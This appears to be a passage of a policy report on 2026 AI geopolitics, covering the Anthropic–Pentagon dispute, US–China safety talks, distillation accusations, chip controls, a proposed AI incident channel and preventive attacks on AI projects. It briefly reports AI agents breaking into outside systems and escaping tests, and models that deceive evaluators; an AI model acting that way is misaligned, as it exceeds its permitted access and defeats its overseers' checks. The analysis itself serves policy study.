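The D.C. Circuit majority answered that a "clean break" was quicker and more certain than reviewing every military system that used Claude. That may justify removing Claude from military work, but not forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to impose such a ban.

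### What each step cost, and how courts limited the damage

Anthropic risked an agreement worth at most $200 million when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but the February orders put far more revenue at risk. Over a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

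Anthropic made these estimates for its lawsuit, and they concern measures that Lin suspended within a month. The D.C. Circuit majority doubted that the label had done special harm to the company's reputation, because its reported value had risen above $900 billion. Anthropic's record share sale in November supports that doubt, although a fast-growing company can still lose business.

The dispute also disrupted the government's own work. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Claude, and other departments blocked access within days. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. According to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed. This suggests that an immediate break would have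 harmed military operations.

Lin's orders blocked the harshest measures, which were Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. They left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government's lawyers also backed down in court, saying that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, so contractors must still keep Claude out of the defence work it covers.

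The dispute therefore never went beyond legal and economic pressure. The government appealed Lin's first order instead of ignoring it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing when it lost.

However, courts restrain a government less in wartime. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active military conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges also have little power over decisions that officials never announce. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly declining to give contractors new work.

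### How rival suppliers changed the bargaining

Anthropic was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, which made it hard to replace at first, but by February it had competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic.

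A buyer or seller with a good alternative can demand more, because it loses less if the talks fail. Anthropic could refuse partly because it had many commercial customers. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company would have taken many of those customers away, so Lin protected Anthropic's ability to refuse when she blocked it.

Competition did not remove every restriction. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon rejected similar limits from Anthropic. The two companies' terms may differ in who interprets them in a doubtful case, which would fit both the idea that the quarrel was about control and Lin's finding that the government wanted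 to punish a critic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater".

Anthropic regained some bargaining power in April with Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Hadas Gold of CNN reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that Trump later said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat. But Michael repeated the charge in November.

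### State laws and a deleted announcement

Companies and governments have found it easier to compromise over state AI laws. The leading AI companies and the Trump administration had argued for a single federal standard because conflicting state laws would slow development, but Congress has not passed one. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers, much like the laws in California and New York. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism". According to Axios, he said that if several big states passed similar laws, they would "de facto create a national standard".

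The companies seem to have objected less to safety reports than to having to follow a different rule in every state. When states copy one another's rules, a company can reuse much of its compliance work, and it matters less who wrote the rule. Anthropic and the Pentagon could not resolve their dispute in a similar way, because a contract that allows all lawful uses cannot also forbid two of them.

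Political funds aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI have spent millions of dollars on rival candidates to shape AI laws. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. These are ordinary ways of fighting over regulation, and neither side has tried to drive the other out of business.

That May, a dispute about testing took place mostly inside the federal government. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of about 30 people in the Commerce Department, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it examine their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements. The announcement disappeared from the office's website within days. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reported at the time that staff had received no explanation. Gold's sources later told her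 that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order.

Officials were also divided over whether a civilian office or a security agency should do the testing. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, suggested that AI models might need approval, as new drugs do, but backed away from the idea after other officials objected. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews, with the NSA in charge of testing. The deletion did not necessarily cancel the May agreements, and Gold's later report still described them as existing. But she found that companies were unsure which models the new reviews would cover.

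The Commerce Department, meanwhile, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and a public version called Fable, because it feared that users could get around their safeguards. Commerce was thus penalising Anthropic for safeguards it considered too weak while another department was penalising the company for restrictions it considered too strict. The two positions were compatible, since Commerce was concerned with the public and the other department with military users, but a company could satisfy one department and still be penalised by the other.

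### Whether such disputes make war more likely

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon did not itself bring the United States closer to war with another country. If it affects that risk, it will probably do so by changing which weapons the military uses.

One argument is that the government's victory in the D.C. Circuit will remove limits on military AI. Suppliers that want defence contracts now have a reason to accept any lawful use of their systems, so autonomous weapons could enter service before they are reliable. A weapon that misidentified a target might start a fight that neither government wanted, and the fight could escalate too fast for officials to stop it.

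Autonomous weapons could also reduce the losses of those who start a war. In the earlier example, each state lost 0.1 by fighting, so the bargaining range was 0.2 wide. If machines replaced soldiers and each state's loss fell to 0.02, the range would shrink to 0.04, and a much smaller disagreement about who would win could prevent a deal. Losses are unlikely to fall that far in a major war, which would still destroy cities and trade.

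The opposing argument is that decisions about war belong with accountable officials. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but Anthropic's managers are unelected and might drop their limits under commercial pressure. Governments also need control of their own forces to keep promises to one another. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither could keep that promise if a supplier decided how its systems behaved. A rival that expected American weapons not to carry out orders might also underestimate American strength.

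The argument from accountability is more persuasive about who should have the final say, but officials may still not set sensible limits. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to the law, and Anthropic complained partly that the law had not caught up with AI. If Congress wrote the limits itself, elected officials would decide and suppliers would know what to expect. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

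Anthropic's own limits had restrained the military very little. It still used Claude in the war with Iran and, reportedly, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The ban on surveillance protected Americans and did not directly affect relations with other states. The dispute has therefore probably changed the risk of war only slightly so far. That could change if autonomous weapons became common and no supplier dared to withhold them. Rival governments may also judge American intentions by the Pentagon's public demand for unrestricted use, whatever its contracts allow.

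## How safety rules become a source of suspicion between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments cannot read each other's military AI contracts, so each has to infer the other's intentions mostly from public actions, which often have more than one possible motive. When the United States restricts sales of advanced chips, it may want to keep dangerous AI out of careless hands, to keep China weak, or both. A rule that one government regards as a precaution can therefore look hostile to the other.

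### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, so that both arm or race. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself, and most means of protection can also be used to attack. A state that buys tanks to guard its border gives its neighbour a reason to buy tanks too, which leaves both poorer and no safer, even if neither wanted to attack.

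According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on how easy attack is compared with defence and on how well states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours much. If the weapons also look different, a state that only wants to be safe can show this by building fortifications, which cannot be used to invade. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and states cannot tell the weapons apart.

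Advanced AI may be close to the worst case, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether its owners plan to use a model to repair their own networks or to break into a rival's. It is still unclear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, but a cautious government may assume it will.

Safety rules can leave a rival suspicious when they slow it more than the country proposing them. Suppose Chinese leaders think it equally likely that the United States wants safety and that it wants to hold China back. A government with either motive would restrict chip sales to China, so the restrictions leave their estimate at 50%. Now suppose the United States proposes a limit that would slow American companies just as much as Chinese ones. If a government that wanted safety would do this 80% of the time, and one that wanted containment only 10% of the time, the Chinese estimate of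 a safety motive should rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. These numbers are invented, but a rule is generally better evidence of good intentions when it also slows the country proposing it.

The theory only partly fits this rivalry, because it applies best to states that want only safety. ABC News reports that President Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins", and Amodei called for measures to preserve the American lead in his September essay on pacing. Chinese officials who suspect that some safety proposals would also hold China back are therefore right. Better communication cannot remove that conflict of interest, though it might keep either government from mistaking the other's wish to stay ahead for preparations to attack.

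### What each country requires of its developers

The United States and China now name many of the same dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released by the national standards committee TC260, lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express.

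China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies may have to complete a security assessment and register with regulators before launching a service. After launch, they must control content, protect users and label what the AI produces. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, so the rules affect development too, but they do not give outside evaluators a continuing role inside AI laboratories.

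The American federal government relies on AI companies to cooperate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that everything the leading companies had done with the government was voluntary, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The reviews that Trump ordered in June are also voluntary. They are classified and focus on models' hacking abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes them as contested and incomplete.

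Companies that signed the September accord with the Trump administration have since promised to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that the controls are meant, among other things, to prevent models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". The Chinese framework covers a similar risk, that models could break out of test environments.

| | China | United States |
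|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | National rules for AI services offered to the public | State laws, such as California's SB 53 |
| Voluntary measures | Framework 3.0 and guides on AI agents | Federal testing before release, and the September accord |
| What national regulators can inspect | Training data, algorithms and risks before launch | Mostly what companies agree to show |
| Outside evaluators during training | No provision for them | Only where a company has agreed |

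Both systems have large gaps. China's binding rules cover services provided to the public, so they may not apply to a developer that releases an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them. In the United States, a company could withdraw from federal testing without breaking any federal law on AI safety.

Each government can point to the other's gaps as evidence of recklessness. Catherine Thorbecke's *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, in The Korea Times, cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with even one release over a year. The article also cites Concordia's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. An American official who knew only the first figure would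 probably conclude that China did not care about safety, although the second suggests that its researchers increasingly do.

### Why the same rule would cost the two countries different amounts

Even if both governments sincerely feared the same danger, they would have reason to prefer different rules. An equal slowdown would keep China in second place, as with pacing among companies, while a capability threshold would restrain the leading American companies first. Restrictions on open-weight models would mostly hurt China, whose companies compete by distributing cheap models that anyone can adapt.

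In his essay calling for pacing, Amodei also called for blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of models. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. American officials have often justified export controls and blacklists on national security grounds, so Chinese officials have some reason to expect them to use AI safety the same way.

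President Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Speakers at a forum in Hong Kong took a similar position after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published further essays on the speed of AI progress. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted to require companies to report incidents, but thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of development rather than powerful people with vested interests.

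The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum, according to its foreign ministry (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). In July, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Neither government favours the other's approach, so talks between the two are the easiest place to start.

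### How distillation became a dispute between governments

Developers routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distil their models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At that point, the dispute was mainly about a breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

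In April, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in a memo that foreign actors were copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also warned that the copiers could "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted by the security industry association ASIS International. A copied model may indeed gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. But Kratsios also complained that the copies undercut American products on price and might not be "ideologically neutral", so Chinese officials could easily dismiss the safety warning as a cover for commercial and political complaints.

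The quarrel worsened when Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. China's commerce ministry denied this and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* reports that the ministry called the American position "artificial intelligence hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies.

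On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they had targeted for distillation, according to MeriTalk. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

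Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to a foreign company. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

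The account and exchange counts are good evidence that someone was extracting Claude's outputs on a large scale. It is harder to tell how much those outputs improved the Chinese models, because the companies also do their own research. Even if the Chinese government knew about the extraction, it may not have ordered it. These distinctions affect the risk of conflict because the United States might tolerate commercial cheating more readily than a state campaign against its leading industry.

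Anthropic could sue an American company for copying Claude, but it would find it much harder to enforce its terms of service against a company in China, such as Moonshot, so it gains from turning to the American government. Moonshot might have settled a dispute with Anthropic by paying it, but once the American government accuses Moonshot of copying Claude, a concession by the company would look like a defeat for China.

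In October the United States did impose sanctions in a separate case of alleged theft. It sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing the company's AI secrets. ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response. Both disputes have therefore so far been limited to public criticism and legal and economic pressure.

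### Chip controls

Beijing most often cites chip controls as proof that the United States wants to contain China. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, on grounds of national security, and later blocked purchases through some overseas affiliates. In November 2026 it added controls on chip smuggling and limited Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres in third countries. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, China's commerce ministry called the limits on this remote access an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. On 4 December the foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain".

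The controls could improve safety in two ways. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power, so limiting the supply of chips may limit how many developers can build dangerous systems. A larger American lead could give American companies time to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its advantage divided by the enmity between the teams. If enmity is 0.5 and the controls increase the advantage from 0.2 to 0.3, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

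But the controls may also increase enmity. If they made the rivalry so bitter that enmity rose to 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.3, lower than without the controls. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, so the model cannot show whether chip controls make AI safer, only that a bigger lead may not improve safety if the methods used to get it make losing seem worse.

Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* relays reports that the latest US export controls have slowed work on some Chinese models. The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. As Chinese companies depend less on American hardware, the United States will have less to withhold from them in a later dispute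 and less to offer in exchange for safety measures.

Chip controls have already been part of a truce. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that around the time of the May summit, the United States eased its limits on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* reports that Bessent said in November that China had since ordered few H200s.

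American politics makes further concessions difficult. In late October the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a businesswoman whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. She had worked for a data centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. China calls the spying accusations groundless. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties in Congress for stricter controls. A president who wanted to trade chips for a safety agreement might therefore have trouble keeping the bargain.

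China has begun to propose similar restrictions on exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. An American company that wanted to use such a tool might suspect China's motive, just as Chinese companies suspect the motive for the American controls.

### The attempt to keep the rivalry under control

Official talks on AI safety had been halted for two years when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. They discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session of the dialogue in New York. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks, even though looser controls were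 among Xi's main requests that week.

Later that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government referred to AI. Neither statement defined "incident". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

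In public, Trump was much less enthusiastic than Bessent. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China agreed. Xi, speaking beside Trump at the White House, stressed human control. Chinese officials may have found it hard to tell whether Bessent's proposals reflected what Trump wanted.

The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, which Vice Premier He and Bessent also lead, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue access to senior officials who already meet regularly, but it also makes it easy for either side to delay safety talks over a tariff or a chip rule. Thorbecke argues for separating the safety talks from the trade talks so that neither government uses the risk of catastrophe as leverage. On a call with Bessent on 6 November, He expressed "serious concern" about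 recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's short account does not mention AI.

Four days later Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The American side expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but Bessent said both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

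Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems.

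The understanding is broader but much vaguer than the one Xi reached in 2024 with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves an entire operation and lets AI choose every target, or that a commander must confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Because the promise is unwritten and has no agreed meaning, a clear breach would be hard to identify, so neither government can learn much from it about the other's behaviour.

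The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), an article in Taiwan's United Daily News. No public source appears to confirm that it took place or describe its outcome. In early December the Free Press Journal, relaying a South China Morning Post report, wrote that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not seem to have met separately on the subject in Shenzhen either. The governments may have met quietly, but they had announced the first session within days.

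### How an incident channel could prevent escalation

The July 2026 Hugging Face incident showed that a company's AI agents can break into outside systems without anyone at the company intending it. If an American company's agent similarly entered the network of a Chinese electricity supplier, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States into a system that an enemy might want to disable before a war. They would not know at first whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack by the American government. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

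If China's leaders thought that retaliating over an accident would be one and a half times as harmful as failing to respond to an attack, it would make sense for them to retaliate when the chance of a deliberate attack was above 60%. If they put that chance at 70%, they would be about to retaliate.

If an American official called to say that the intrusion was an accident, the call would do little to reassure China, since a real attacker would say the same. The call would be more convincing if the official identified the agent, listed the systems it had entered and explained how to block it. The company would also shut the agent down, and the Chinese engineers could watch the activity stop. A real attacker would seldom share these details, because doing so would ruin the attack.

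Suppose the United States would send this detailed message after 80% of accidents but only 20% of real attacks. If China's leaders received it, they should lower their estimated probability of a deliberate attack from 70% to 37% (0.14/0.38), and they would not retaliate. If no message came, they should raise it to 90% (0.56/0.62). Once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious, even though a government may be silent only because it does not know what one of its companies has done.

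For that reason, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the channel between them and a common threshold for notifying each other. He suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent's unauthorised access to another country's systems would be likely to trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

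Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts than Chan's. A low threshold would catch intrusions before the agent had done much damage, but officials might stop paying attention if most alerts were trivial. With a high threshold, the first message might arrive after the other side had begun to respond. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would send some incidents straight to the two leaders, especially any that affected the control of nuclear weapons.

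EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Choosing who will staff it is difficult because neither country has one agency in charge of frontier AI. At least nine American bodies have some role, the Asia Society notes, and Chinese responsibilities are similarly scattered. A warning that reached a trade official at night might not get to the people defending the power grid in time.

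Secrecy can also discourage a government from explaining an accident, because the explanation might reveal what an unreleased model can do or how investigators traced the accident. The government might also fear that its rival would use the admission to demand compensation or embarrass an American or Chinese company. Both governments have a stronger reason to share these details while the agent is still spreading, because they may need each other's help to stop it. Whether either government could check the other's account is part of the wider problem of verification.

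The channel could only prevent a misunderstanding from causing a conflict that neither side wanted. It would not stop an intrusion meant as an attack, or a government that had decided to sabotage a rival's AI project.

### Hotlines that worked, and calls that nobody answered

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive and be translated. The following year the two governments set up a direct line, which used teleprinters because written messages were less likely to be misunderstood than speech. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship. Without that explanation, Soviet leaders might have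 thought that the United States was entering the war.

An alert about an AI agent would also explain a sudden action that could look like an attack. But Johnson knew where the aircraft were going, because American commanders had sent them. A president might know very little about an AI agent that had escaped from a company's test, and would have to rely on engineers who were still trying to understand it.

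The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour as well as communication. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required crews to signal their intentions. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations. By common estimates, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the mid-1970s. Relations were improving anyway, so the agreement was probably not the only cause. But the navies kept meeting annually even after relations worsened again at the end of the decade.

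A similar agreement on AI would need rules about what agents may do, such as a ban on testing them against the other country's hospitals or power stations. Naval officers could usually see which ship had come too close and who commanded it, but an AI agent can work through computers in several countries, and investigators may take weeks to find its developer. The two navies also shared the risk of a collision roughly equally, while China may see rules about frontier models as a way to protect the American lead.

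China has a worse record of crisis communication than the Soviet Union did. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, and the American ambassador's calls went unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

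Technical failure does not explain these cases. Chinese leaders have often treated military contact as something the other side earns by good behaviour, and some Chinese strategists think a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. Local officials may also be unwilling to speak before the leadership has agreed on a position. An AI channel would face all of these problems, and officials might have less time to use it. In 2001 the damaged American plane was on the ground at Hainan while the ambassador waited, but an AI agent could keep entering new systems during a similar delay.

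Military contacts were better in late 2026. Officials from the two defence departments discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their navies reviewed rules for encounters at sea and in the air later that month, according to Global Times (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks about AI before an emergency. These would let officials learn whom to call and agree on what an alert means.

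Such habits can break down when they are most needed. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the same kind of naval talks it held in November 2026, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel that depends on the state of trade negotiations could be suspended in the same way, perhaps over a new chip rule.

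## When a state might attack another's AI project

Even with a reliable hotline, a government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears that the project will succeed and give the rival a decisive advantage, or that it will fail and cause a loss of control.

### Two reasons to attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on sabotage. It argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.

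A state might attack another's AI project solely because it fears that humans will lose control of the AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow force against a state building superintelligence if diplomacy failed. The proposal envisions narrowly targeted airstrikes that stop once the threat is gone. It includes this option partly because some governments may wrongly expect to benefit from recklessly built superintelligence.

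The following example, devised for this report, shows how a disagreement about safety could decide whether a state attacks. To a state that fears only loss of control, an attack looks worthwhile when:

(chance that the attack works) × (believed chance of disaster) × (loss from a disaster) > cost of the attack

Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project, a disaster would be a loss of 100, and attacking would mean a loss of 10, including any retaliation. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 20% expects an attack to prevent a loss of 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12, which is more than 10, so it attacks. A government that puts the chance at 1% expects to prevent a loss of only 0.6, so it does not attack. Attacking becomes worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above about 17%. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to 99%, so two governments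 with different advisers could easily reach opposite decisions.

An attack would be less necessary if both states agreed that the risk was high. If the builder also put the chance of disaster at 20%, it would expect to lose 20 by continuing, so it would have its own reason to stop. It might still continue if it feared losing the race more than it feared the disaster.

Agreeing on the facts does not remove the fear of dominance. If both sides are sure that the project will work and that the winner could dictate terms to everyone else, the builder has more reason to continue and its rival has more reason to attack.

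Better precautions may therefore not be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the worried state also sees a one-in-four chance that the builder would use its AI to dominate others if it kept control of it, a loss of 50. The gain from attacking is then 0.6 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 50) = 18. If the builder's precautions cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 5%, the gain falls to about 10.1, still slightly more than the state would lose by attacking. If the state didn't fear dominance, the gain would fall to 3.

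### What makes a preventive attack more likely

In a study for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash asked when states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, identifies four main influences on the decision to attack. Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, summarises them in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

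| Influence | An attack is more likely if | An attack is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AI improves itself, quickly changes the military balance and gives the first state a lasting lead | AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, so others can catch up |
| Whether an attack would work | Progress depends on a few vulnerable data centres | Data centres are dispersed, well protected and easy to replace |
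| The cost of attacking | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Leaders expect the fighting to escalate |
| Expectations about the rival | Leaders expect it to attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

An attack would be tempting only if several of these conditions held at once, which fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely. They also found that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly would have stronger forces than its rival and a clearer idea of what it stood to lose.

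The leading country could be the attacker. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. Its author, Jacob Stokes, thinks the US government should consider striking Chinese data centres if China made a surprise breakthrough, perhaps even before China had AGI.

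The RAND study implies, as Clark points out, that convincing leaders of AI's importance may make war more likely, because leaders who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to attack. Warnings about loss of control may have the same effect, although they can also persuade whoever is building the AI to slow down.

Not knowing what AGI could do might make leaders more anxious to act, but it might also make them unwilling to take great risks over a vague and distant danger, according to a study summarised in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

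It is unclear whether slowing AI progress would make an attack less likely. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, and that faster, more open progress might be more stable. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, thinks the danger is speed, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Slower progress would give states longer to adjust to a shift in power, which should ease the commitment problem, but it would help less if each side spent that time unsure what the other was hiding.

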